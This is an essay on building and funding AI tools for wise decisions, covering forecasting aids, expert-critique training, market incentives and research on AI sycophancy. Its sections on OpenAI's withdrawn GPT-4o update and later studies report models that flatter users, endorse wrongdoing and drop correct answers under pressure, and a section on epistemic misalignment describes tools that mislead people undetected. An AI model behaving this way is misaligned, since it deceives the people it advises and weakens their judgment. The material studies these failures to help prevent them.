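Suppose a team wants to train a model on 500 past decisions by town councils, companies, aid agencies and hospitals. The team chooses unfamiliar, high-stakes decisions without looking at how they turned out, because a collection of famous disasters would teach the model to object to everything. Each file contains only what the decision-makers could have known at the time. The team changes the names and drops any case whose outcome the model has already learned.

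Two experts with different outlooks then spend three hours each on every case, without knowing the outcome. They write down what the decision-makers overlooked, what they should have done, and what information would change that advice. At $100 an hour, this costs $300,000. In one case, an aid agency has to decide whether to move its food stores before a possible flood. One expert warns that the trucks may get stuck on the new route. The other points out that a firmer forecast will come too late to move anything. The team keeps both critiques so the model learns about the risks of both moving the food and waiting.

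The experts have to write out their reasoning as well as their verdicts. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), researchers trained an open model on chemistry answers without the reasoning behind them. The model got more answers right but quickly lost its ability to produce valid reasoning. A team can't see this loss from scores alone, so it should also count how many of its model's answers come with usable reasoning.

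The team trains the model on 300 cases and uses 50 to check progress. It seals the other 150 for the final test. These are all from hospitals, and the team keeps hospital cases out of training so that the test covers a field new to the model.

The team also trains a control model on the same 300 files, but teaches it to summarise them and answer factual questions. It saves many versions of the control during training and picks the one that scores the same on general tests as the model trained on critiques. Because the scores match, better advice from the critique-trained model is unlikely to be just a result of higher general ability. To allow for luck in training, the team trains five copies of each model and tests each matched pair on 30 of the sealed cases.

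An editor puts the two models' answers into the same plain style. A panel that doesn't know which is which then chooses the answer more likely to prevent a serious mistake. The team sets a target in advance of 88 wins in 150 comparisons for the model trained on critiques, which it would reach only about 2 per cent of the time if the models were equally good. The test can miss a real improvement, since a model whose answers the panel would choose 60 per cent of the time in the long run has about a one in three chance of missing the target. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a long-run rate of 55 per cent, the team would need about 780 cases.

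The team applies the stopping rule halfway through. It first prepares only 200 training cases and the 50 progress cases, which uses half the money, then trains both models and compares them. If the general scores have risen but the model trained on critiques wins fewer than 25 of the 50 comparisons, the team stops and saves $150,000. A method with a true win rate of 60 per cent would fail this check about 6 per cent of the time. A useless method would pass it more than half the time, so the sealed cases are still necessary. If neither the general scores nor the judgment improves, the team may revise the critiques once and try again before it has to stop.

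If the project continues but the model wins fewer than 88 of the sealed comparisons, the team publishes the result and doesn't build a larger version, even if the general scores have risen. The team uses the sealed cases only once, because if it kept adjusting its method and retesting on the same 150 hospital decisions, it would eventually reach 88 by luck.

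## Choosing which reasoning and decision tools to build, and when

Funding tools that help people use existing AI models can prevent some bad decisions, even without training a wiser model. Many of these tools fall under AI for epistemics, which covers only part of what a wise decision requires.

### What accurate beliefs leave undecided

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to demolish 60 homes to make room for a flood barrier. With a good forecasting tool, the councillors could learn that a serious flood has a 20 per cent chance of happening within ten years and would probably damage 900 homes. They would still have to weigh the losses of 60 families against a risk to everyone else. They may also be asking the wrong question if moving a riverside school would remove most of the danger to life.

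Accurate beliefs are only one input to a wise choice, and the other inputs are the hardest to check against ground truth. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden names forecasting and philosophy as subjects on which good AI advice would be especially useful early. His philosophical questions include when people should settle on their moral views and when they should keep deliberating, and how happy they should be to share power with many others. Forecasters can soon show whether their tools work, which could lead funders to support only forecasting.

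### Finnveden's criteria

In the August 2024 essay for Forethought that contrasts understanding with building, Finnveden writes that he prefers projects that will still matter in several years or that show important people what AI advice can do.

Work on these tools can stop mattering for two reasons. The first is that methods that make good use of more computing tend to overtake methods that rely on human knowledge, which AI researchers call the bitter lesson. A team might spend a year writing a careful twelve-step procedure for forecasting, only for the next model to forecast better without it. The second reason is that large companies may do the same work with far more money. Finnveden would not fund agents that can work on longer tasks or navigate websites, because companies already have huge incentives to build them.

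Two of his favourite projects avoid both problems. One is a set of experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth on questions that are hard to check. The other is software that writes forecasting questions and later settles them automatically, so that more computing produces more training data.

A demonstration can be useful even if a better tool replaces it within a year, because a government or AI company that is impressed by it may start investing in AI advice. Finnveden is only moderately convinced by this argument, because leaders may judge AI by how clever the latest model seems in general. Human forecasting has also never caught on widely. He thinks AI forecasting has better prospects, since developers are already used to scoring models with numbers, while established professions are slow to change their habits.

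He singles out forecasting and strategic analysis because he can imagine AI companies either working on them continuously and sharing the results with other institutions, or using their models almost entirely for technical research. He admits this may just reflect his ignorance. But if both futures are possible, early investment could affect which one happens.

Some work also becomes harder or impossible later. A developer who wants to train a model on text in date order, so that it can practise predicting what came next, has to decide this before an expensive training run begins, and should first check on small models that the order does no harm. Experiments on human forecasters have to run as events unfold, because researchers can keep the events of 2026 out of a model's training data but can't remove them from people's memories. People may also find it easier to agree on a method before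 they know which side of their disputes it will favour.

Two years later, the same criteria favour somewhat different projects. Chandak and colleagues have trained a forecasting model on automatically generated questions, and *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that enough people are probably willing to invest in forecasting. A small funder should now leave improving general forecasting skill to other funders and pay for what they are likely to neglect, such as carefully dated text and experiments with people.

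### Five tools

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series of proposals for tools that near-term AI could make possible. Four of the tools below come from that series. The fifth, an adviser for governments, combines several earlier ideas.

On-demand forecasting would be as easy to use as a search engine. Suppose a hospital manager asks whether she will have enough nurses next winter. The tool described in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) first turns this into questions with definite answers, such as whether more than 12 per cent of nursing posts will be vacant on 1 January. It then looks up how often this has happened at similar hospitals, searches for other relevant information and estimates a probability for each question. Finally, it explains how these questions might differ from what she meant.

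Forethought considers a basic AI forecasting tool feasible now and says current systems are comparable to strong human forecasters. AIA Forecaster's results support that comparison, but only on fairly easy questions. Models often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything they have seen, and some of the most important questions are of this kind.

Scenario planning helps people explore what might happen under different options. A hospital manager could describe a plan to close two wards. Language models would play the nurses' union, the health ministry and a neighbouring hospital, and another model, the "game master", would decide how their actions affect each other. The tool would run the scenario hundreds of times and report which events most affected the outcome. A basic version is feasible, but nobody can check how accurate a scenario is until the period it covers arrives.

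A large number of runs can make the results look more reliable than they are. If 180 out of 300 runs end in a strike, the manager might conclude that the chance of a strike is 60 per cent, give or take 5.5 points. But that margin covers only the randomness of the simulation. If the game master underestimates how angry the nurses are, all 300 runs contain the same mistake. The tool is therefore safer for finding possible outcomes than for estimating how likely they are.

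Real-time decision aids check for mistakes as people work. The January instalment of Forethought's *Design Sketches* series (2026) describes a "guardian angel" that would read a user's messages, documents and calendar, with permission. It would look for legal, financial or personal risks, and for signs that the user is tired or in a hurry. Depending on the danger, it might do nothing, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning. Forethought thinks no part of this is clearly out of reach, but making it reliable would be a major software project. It suggests starting with a plug-in that detects angry emails before the user sends them.

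These aids have to be very reliable because the messages they should catch are rare. Suppose an official would seriously regret one in 500 of her messages. An aid that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly objects to 2 per cent of the rest will interrupt her about eleven times in 500 messages, and only about one interruption will be justified. She will probably switch it off. For half its warnings to be justified, it could wrongly object to only about 0.2 per cent of harmless messages. Aids for a few high-stakes decisions, such as large financial trades, are a better place to start because users will tolerate more false alarms.

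Reliability tracking would show how often a public figure has been right. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a tool that collects a person's past statements, sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and checks them against primary sources and later events. Each type gets a separate score, so a minister might score well for accuracy about the economy but poorly for keeping promises on housing. Early prototypes exist, and Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. A related tool is already in use on the social network X, where AI systems have begun to write notes correcting misleading posts, although people still have to approve them.

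Public figures could improve their scores by saying only obvious things or deleting predictions that failed, so Forethought would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. Vague statements are harder to handle, because a model has to interpret a minister's promise that "we will fix housing" before it can check whether the promise was kept.

Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley recommend that an adviser for governments also tell officials what they should have asked. For example, a minister might ask which of two companies should supply an AI system for processing benefit claims. The adviser could compare their prices and error rates, then point out that neither contract lets the ministry move its records to another supplier. The "deep briefing" tool in Forethought's January instalment would provide much of the background by looking for precedents, working out who would gain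 or lose, testing each option for weaknesses and listing what is still unknown. But current models do worse the more a decision depends on its particular details, and it often takes those details to see that someone has asked the wrong question.

Finnveden suggests putting such an adviser in a non-partisan agency. His model is the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s so that Congress would depend less on the executive branch for budget information. An AI agency could similarly make a government less dependent on AI companies' advice and keep one party from controlling the adviser. Finnveden expects working with governments to be slow, so he weakly favors developing the tools elsewhere first.

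### Better than a chatbot?

Ordinary chatbots already give advice, research topics and help people think through decisions. Forethought accepts that dedicated tools may be no better, in which case it would be wiser to persuade chatbot companies to improve their products. A funder should therefore compare every proposed tool with the best general assistant available at the time.

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a non-profit that supports new projects, used this kind of comparison in a competition with about $200,000 in prizes, which it announced in June 2026. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, Sourbut and Jacobson (2026) asked entrants for ways to use AI to investigate difficult questions and produce results that others could check and build on. According to the competition's *Judging Criteria*, an entry should help people reason meaningfully better than they would with standard AI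 research tools.

The test cases were the origin of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. The COVID-19 case shows how much room for improvement there is. After 15 hours of debate, two expert judges decided firmly that the virus had come from animals, but six independent statistical analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude. A tool that showed which assumptions caused the differences would help readers even if it gave no verdict. Sourbut and Jacobson wanted tools to record where each claim came from, how claims support or contradict each other, and when people are counting the same evidence twice.

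The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) has also funded people directly. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on pilot projects. The Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees* lists a benchmark of whether AI improves or damages people's ability to form beliefs. Prizes and grants show that people are working on these tools, but funders need results on real decisions to tell which tools work.

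### How the bottleneck moves

Until about 2024, model quality was the main obstacle to these tools. *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that by 2026 the main obstacle was more often development effort, since existing models were good enough for several useful tools that nobody had built. As AI takes over more research and programming, anyone who can pay for enough computing will be able to buy that effort. The main obstacles will then be a lack of computing, user trust and ground truth.

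Obtaining ground truth may be the step in tool development that is hardest to speed up. A tool can become fairly useful by relying on a model's general good sense, but to make it excellent, its developers need a way to tell good answers from better ones. If that means asking people, collecting their judgments will take up a growing share of the time and money as the other steps get faster.

Suppose a team is building an adviser for governments. Engineering takes 24 months and collecting judgments from experienced officials takes 18, so doing one after the other takes 42 months. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, that stage takes 2.4 months and the whole project takes 20.4. Collecting judgments then takes up 88 per cent of the project's time, up from 43 per cent.

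The order of the work now matters a great deal. Suppose the team can do only one job at a time, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after 18 months. If the team starts with engineering, the six months of engineering left at that point take only 0.6 months. It then spends 18 months collecting judgments and finishes after 36.6 months. If it collects the judgments first, it finishes after 20.4 months. If the speed-up never comes, both orders take 42 months.

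If the team collects judgments first, it may ask officials for the wrong thing and waste 18 months of their time. Building a rough prototype for two months before collecting them would reduce that risk and delay the finish only from 20.4 to 22.2 months.

Forethought recommends two kinds of early data work that happen at human speed. Teams can collect judgments about what wise decisions look like, or set up ways to record people's reasoning, such as researchers' internal discussions, over several years. A Cosmos Institute grant funds a device that captures spoken reasoning in scientific laboratories.

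### The case for waiting

Building a tool now can be worthwhile even if AI will soon make it very cheap to build, because the tool can prevent mistakes in the meantime. Suppose a tool would cost $1 million today but $50,000 in two years. Its users make 40 important decisions a year, and a bad mistake in any of them costs $5 million. Waiting saves $950,000 but leaves 80 decisions without the tool. Building it now is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a bad mistake by more than about 0.24 percentage points per decision, since 80 × $5 million × 0.0024 is roughly $950,000.

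A tool that works should easily achieve that, but the reduction must be measured against what users would achieve with an ordinary chatbot, which will also improve over the two years. A tool that does no better than a chatbot is a waste of $1 million, even if its users find it useful. Waiting is also reasonable for tools such as the guardian angel, which people won't tolerate until it is very reliable.

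The argument for waiting is weakest for tools meant to help people through the arrival of advanced AI. Finnveden points out that nobody knows whether AI will become good at analysing the resulting problems before or after it can cause them. A government that waits for development costs to fall may get the tools after it has made the decisions it needed them for. The best compromise is to begin the slow human work now and leave as much of the engineering as possible until it is cheaper.

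| Tool | Start now | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand forecasting | Collect text with reliable dates, and questions that officials really ask | A polished service for the public |
| Scenario planning | Record how experienced game masters judge the effects of decisions | Large numbers of detailed simulations |
| Real-time decision aids | Ask volunteers which messages and decisions they regret weeks later | Software that follows users across all their programs |
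| Reliability tracking | Save dated public statements before anyone deletes them | Scoring thousands of people |
| Government advisers | Ask officials which questions they wish they had asked | Automatic briefings on every subject |

### Epistemic misalignment

A tool can become very powerful and still lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing. Forethought calls this epistemic misalignment. The danger comes when a team lacks ground truth and its methods are strong enough to keep improving the tool, but the standard they use is slightly wrong. With weaker methods, the tool would stop improving. This can happen even if the tool has no bad aims of its own. A tool that does have bad aims could deceive people only on questions where nobody can check the answers.

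The risk is greatest in conceptual research, because people are bad at telling whether an explanation has clarified something or just feels satisfying. Suppose a model produces explanations of what "consent" means, and one in ten clarifies the concept. Raters approve 80 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the others, which comes to 35 per cent of all the explanations. The developer then trains the model to produce only the kinds of explanation that raters approve, in the same proportions. The developer sees approval rise from 35 to 100 per cent, but the share of explanations that clarify the concept rises only from 10 to 23 per cent.

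Forecasting tools can be wrong too, but their users can find the errors by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Suppose a tool gives a 70 per cent chance to events that happen 60 per cent of the time. After 200 such forecasts, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the 10-point gap will usually be visible. Users of a tool that explains consent have no similar check, even after 200 explanations. People may act on a forecast and so change the outcome, but Forethought expects this to become serious only once people trust AI forecasts a great deal.

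Forecasts that reach decades ahead are closer to conceptual research. Their answers exist but arrive too late to correct the tool. Finnveden would use forecasts of one to twelve months to learn what kinds of reasoning work, then apply those lessons to longer forecasts. He wants lessons that people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to do badly", because it is hard to judge whether a 100,000-word instruction that nobody understands will still work over longer periods. He would also have a team make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether the people it advises notice. If those people make terrible forecasts about the next few months, they should assume that an AI could also deceive them about the next 30 years.

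Finnveden is optimistic that reasoning methods that succeed on questions with known answers will also help in philosophy. These methods may help prevent mistakes that occur with both kinds of question, such as accepting an argument that would be equally persuasive for a false conclusion. But a method can predict elections very well without helping with Carlsmith's problem of how to extend the idea of manipulation to new cases.

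Forethought also suggests looking for forms of self-play that would lead towards the truth. In self-play, a system sets itself tasks and learns from the results. This works in chess because the rules determine who has won. Nobody has yet found an equivalent rule for judging philosophical arguments, and a system trained under a bad rule will get better at winning by that rule without necessarily getting closer to the truth.

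This difference should affect when the tools are released. It makes sense to release a forecasting tool early, with clear warnings, because every settled question adds to its record. A conceptual tool should first pass a test that doesn't depend on whether people like its answers. For example, researchers could plant a serious flaw in each of 50 philosophical arguments, mix them with 50 sound ones, and ask readers to find the flaws. If readers find 40 flaws on their own but only 25 with the tool's help, and wrongly flag at least as many sound arguments, the tool is making them worse at judging arguments and shouldn't be released, even if they say it helped.

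## Getting wise assistants built and used against market incentives

A tool that passes such a test still needs someone to pay for it and people who want to use it. Companies build and sell most AI assistants, so much depends on what their customers reward. Customers reward some kinds of good judgment generously and others hardly at all.

### What customers will pay for

Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent places 2,500 orders a month, and 2 per cent of them contain a mistake that costs $500 on average. An agent that makes half as many mistakes would save the wholesaler $12,500 a month. Trying each agent on about 2,300 orders would give the wholesaler an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to improve this kind of judgment, especially as agents do more work unsupervised. Lawsuits and bad publicity add to the pressure when an agent's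 mistake harms someone else.

Now suppose the wholesaler's directors want advice on ten large decisions a year, such as whether to buy a competitor. Suppose also that a tenth of these decisions are serious mistakes, and that a wiser assistant would halve that share. To have the same chance of noticing the difference, the directors would need to make about 430 decisions with each assistant, which would take 43 years per assistant. Until then, they could only judge the advice by how convincing it sounds.

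The benefits of good advice can also come late and go mostly to other people. An assistant might warn a chemical company that a cheap storage tank will leak in ten years. Heeding the warning would save the company a $1 million fine and the nearby town $9 million in medical and cleanup costs. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the company's saving is worth about $390,000 today, so it has no financial reason to pay more than that for the warning. The manager who would approve the payment may also have left by the time the tank leaks.

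AI companies face the same problem when they divide their own budgets, because a team that improves coding can show results long before one that improves strategic advice.

AI companies are nevertheless hiring philosophers. In Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, calls the departures from university departments a "haemorrhaging". Amanda Askell, Anthropic's leading philosopher, led the work on Claude's latest constitution. Jörg Noller, who studies philosophy and AI in Munich, says models trained in the Socratic method, which uses questions to expose contradictions, are less eager to please. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, believes efforts to make models humbler have reduced made-up answers across the industry.

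These are the views of people who work in the field, and the article doesn't count the hires. It reports that 5.1 per cent of American philosophy graduates were unemployed in 2024, compared with 7 per cent of computer science graduates, but those figures cover every kind of job. Hiring philosophers shows that companies see some value in their work, but not that the work makes the products wiser.

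### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Although its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. The update also encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

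Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In *30th April 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". He also writes that the episode had become a big story and that several journalists had already contacted him (Willison 2025).

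Users' complaints helped end the flattery that their ratings had helped produce. This is some evidence that a company's concern for its reputation protects its customers, but the flattery here was blatant. An assistant that is only a little too agreeable may never make the news. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when users like the model, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

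### How flattery affects users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When given 2,000 online forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

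Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those who got the endorsing model felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. In another experiment, people thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect users.

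The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral model, so they can't show whether an ordinary assistant leaves people worse off than no assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied that question with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without an assistant, after a chat with an ordinary one, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

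The ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, the chats moved the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent expected the chats to push people's choices further apart. Apparently the assistant supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. The more sycophantic version reduced this benefit, but it didn't make people more extreme than those who decided alone.

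The two studies disagree less than they seem to, partly because people dividing up an investment have less pride at stake than people who have hurt a friend. The studies also compared different amounts of flattery. In the second, participants found the extra-sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already sycophantic.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed to be accurate, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. When a user kept insisting on wrong answers, the accurate version still had 82 per cent of its answers right at the end, compared with 60 per cent for the version without special instructions and 9 per cent for the strongly sycophantic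 version.

Another 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one of the four versions. Those who used the accurate version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one. Together with Conlon and Schwardmann's results, this suggests that current assistants already flatter users about as much as users like, so a company gains little by adding flattery and risks losing approval by removing some. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no clear rise in sycophancy over time among 54 models from eight companies, which is consistent with companies having already reached the level users prefer.

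An honest assistant might still be popular if it spoke more warmly. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both how often the model disagreed and how warmly it spoke, so users may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement.

Other experiments show what attracts people to flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without telling them which was which. Of these, 54.6 per cent liked the sycophantic one best, mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used a sycophantic assistant became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of a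 neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

Training on users' preferences can make this worse, as it did at OpenAI. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to several versions of a model without knowing how they differed. They preferred the versions trained on people's earlier ratings, but that training had also made the model more sycophantic and more likely to encourage a relationship with the user.

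Users often fail to notice when advice is bad. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 beginners worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and rated them about equally helpful and reliable. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that in one experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer about a fifth of the time. People who could ask an AI almost never declined, even when they could earn money for accuracy. Their confidence also nearly doubled.

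### Do people pay for disagreement?

There is little evidence that customers pay more for calibrated or dissenting advice. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to measuring demand, because participants' choices about reusing the same chatbot could have real consequences. Participants were less willing to reuse the extra-sycophantic assistant, but the difference was small and could be due to chance. This is evidence that people don't want extreme flattery, but it doesn't indicate that they want criticism.

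Nearly half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' test chose the neutral or the challenging assistant, and those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. People like these could be a large market, but nobody in the test had to pay. IBM sells models with settings that let companies adjust the balance between values such as individual freedom and social harmony. Companies evidently want this control, but they could use it to make the model agree with them.

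People may also like advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred ChatGPT's advice to another person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

A developer could measure demand for dissent by selling companies two versions of an assistant, one of which always presents the best case against the user's plan. After a year, the developer would show each company how its decisions had turned out, then record which version it renewed and at what price.

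### Trust lock-in

A bad assistant may keep its customers even after a better one arrives. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others use. *AI for AI for Epistemics* uses the term "trust lock-in" for cases where a tool gains undeserved trust and then becomes hard to displace. Someone with a political agenda could build a tool that looks neutral. More probably, a mediocre tool would reach the market first, and its developer would have commercial reasons to let it praise itself and criticise its rivals.

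Suppose a fifth of a tool's users reconsider using it each year. If those users consult an independent reviewer and 80 per cent switch to a better rival, the tool loses 16 per cent of its users each year and has 42 per cent left after five years. If they ask the tool instead and it persuades nine out of ten to stay, it has 90 per cent left.

The danger of lock-in depends on how easily users can check a tool's results. A new forecasting tool can win customers with a better record, but a tool that tells people which news to believe has no equally clear record, and it also influences what its users hear about its competitors. Good developers can't avoid the problem by waiting, because somebody else will then be first. Forethought warns that people who worry about lock-in may leave the early market to people who don't.

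### Feedback loops in public reasoning

Forethought sees similar loops in how whole societies form beliefs. People with good information and tools are better at recognising which new tools deserve their trust. Forethought warned in an earlier list of project ideas that people with poor information and tools may no longer have the judgment to switch to better ones.

AI adds two feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so an error can return in the next generation. Early assistants also shape what customers expect, and therefore what companies can sell. Someone who has used an agreeable assistant for years may think an assistant that argues with her is broken.

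In the past, such loops were limited because a government that wanted to mislead its citizens needed many helpers, some of whom would refuse or tell others, and because people learned to distrust sources that had deceived them. Forethought expects AI to weaken both limits, because it can replace the helpers and can change what people read faster than people adapt. Facts and news from other countries still limit how wrong people's beliefs can become, but less so if people get all their news through the same AI system.

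Forethought describes a good outcome in which anyone can easily check where a claim came from, people rarely gain from deception, and governments make more careful decisions in less time. In the bad outcome it describes, people retreat into AI-filtered bubbles and seldom encounter outside views. Rich companies and states distract the public from whatever is inconvenient, but their own AI systems learn from the same distorted information, so these companies and states gradually lose track of what is true as well.

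How much public reasoning improves or declines depends on the strength of the feedback loops. Suppose it improves by 10 points, and each gain leads to another half as large. The total improvement is 10 / (1 − 0.5), or 20 points. If each gain leads to another 80 per cent as large, the total is 50. The improvement levels off unless each gain leads to another at least as large, in which case it continues until something else stops it. The same arithmetic applies to losses. Forethought doesn't estimate how large each gain or loss would be relative to the one before. One of its examples, cults that separate members from doubting relatives, shows that such loops exist, but a country is much harder to isolate than a cult.

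One reader of the essay thinks most of the difficulty is getting people to want accurate beliefs, since people who feel threatened often care more about loyalty to their group. If so, better tools alone won't start the good loop, because the people who need them most won't use them.

### Remedies and how they fail

**Public evaluations** are the cheapest place to start. *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that organisations with good motives but little money evaluate tools instead of building them, which would also give richer developers a reason to improve theirs. An evaluator could solve the wholesaler's problem by combining many companies' records. If a hundred companies each make ten large decisions a year, one year produces 1,000 cases, enough to compare two assistants once the outcomes are known. An insurer that pays for its clients' mistakes would have good reason to collect these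 records. But companies may hide their worst decisions, and developers may train their models to do well on the tests.

Regulators could go further and require sycophancy tests before a release, as Cheng and colleagues propose. Such a rule would have covered the gap in OpenAI's tests in 2025, but it would do less about problems that nobody has thought to measure yet.

**Auditable tools** keep records that outsiders can inspect, such as which sources an answer relied on and whether anyone paid for a recommendation. Developers could offer this voluntarily, or a law could require it. The records help only if someone has time to read them, but an auditor who does could check, for example, how two tools reached different conclusions about a news story.

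Governments and large companies can set procurement standards, conditions that a product must meet before they buy it. A health ministry could require an assistant to pass secret tests and insist on a contract that lets the ministry change suppliers easily. Because the ministry is a large customer, developers might then improve the version they sell to everyone. But officials might buy the cheapest product that just passes, or write standards so expensive to meet that only the largest companies can compete.

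**Philanthropic or public development** removes the need to please paying customers. A foundation could fund an assistant for town councils that no company would find profitable. But the foundation would struggle to match commercial rivals' computing budgets, and a government that pays for an assistant may want it to favour the government. Forethought admits that organisations with both enough money and the right incentives may be hard to find.

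Legislators could impose **duties of loyalty** on AI advisers, like a doctor's duty to put the patient's interests first. The developer would have to disclose conflicts of interest and couldn't secretly steer users towards its own products. This addresses trust lock-in directly. But disloyalty would be hard to prove in court from a single answer, so the court would need statistics from thousands of conversations. Flattery is harder to prohibit, because the developer can argue that users chose it. Doctors also broadly agree on what competent treatment is, while advisers on company takeovers have no comparable standard. Finally, a loyal adviser can still help its client harm other people.

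With an **advance commitment to buy**, a funder promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed standard. Donors have used such commitments to encourage vaccine development. Suppose an AI adviser for governments would cost $20 million to develop, has a 60 per cent chance of working, and would earn $8 million in ordinary sales if it worked. The developer's expected revenue is only $4.8 million, so it won't try. If funders promise another $26 million for a working product, expected revenue rises to 0.6 × $34 million, or $20.4 million, which just exceeds the cost. The funders pay nothing if the product fails. However, they must define success precisely years in advance, and the developer will build whatever meets that definition.

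Funders should probably pay for evaluations first, because most of the other remedies depend on them. A ministry can't set a useful standard, and a foundation can't promise to buy a wise assistant, unless someone can tell whether an assistant is wise.

### Telling a wise assistant from one that sounds wise

Some of Naveed and Fain's tests are simple enough for a buyer to copy. In one, the model received two accounts of each of 1,591 quarrels, one from each side. The ordinary version told both sides that they weren't at fault in 25 per cent of the quarrels, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 63 per cent. In another, the model commented on the same piece of work twice, once with a remark that the user really liked it and once without. When the two comments differed in warmth, the ordinary version was warmer after the remark 95 per cent of the time and the accurate version 65 per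 cent. A model that ignored the remark would be warmer after it about half the time.

Buyers also need to catch assistants that have merely learned to be stubborn or critical, so some tests should reward a change of mind.

| What to try | A wise assistant | One that only sounds wise |
|---|---|---|
| Object to a correct answer, first without a reason and later with important new evidence | Keeps its answer the first time and reconsiders the second | Gives in both times, or neither |
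| Describe the same dispute from each side | Reaches the same verdict | Tells each side that it is right |
| Present the same plan as your own and as a rival's | Finds the same faults | Finds fault mainly with the rival's |
| Ask who should do a job that the assistant does badly | Recommends a better tool or a person | Recommends itself |
| Ask the supplier for dated advice and its results | The records include failures | The supplier offers only success stories and satisfaction scores |
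| Ask the supplier when it last delayed a release that users liked | It can name a case and the test that caused the delay | It has never gone against users' ratings |

A buyer should write new cases from her own work. With a hundred disputes, each told from both sides, a result of 25 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 points. That would distinguish the ordinary version from the strongly sycophantic one, but not from the accurate one, which told both sides they weren't at fault in 19 per cent of the quarrels. A regulator comparing two good assistants would therefore need many more cases than a buyer who only wants to avoid a strongly sycophantic one.
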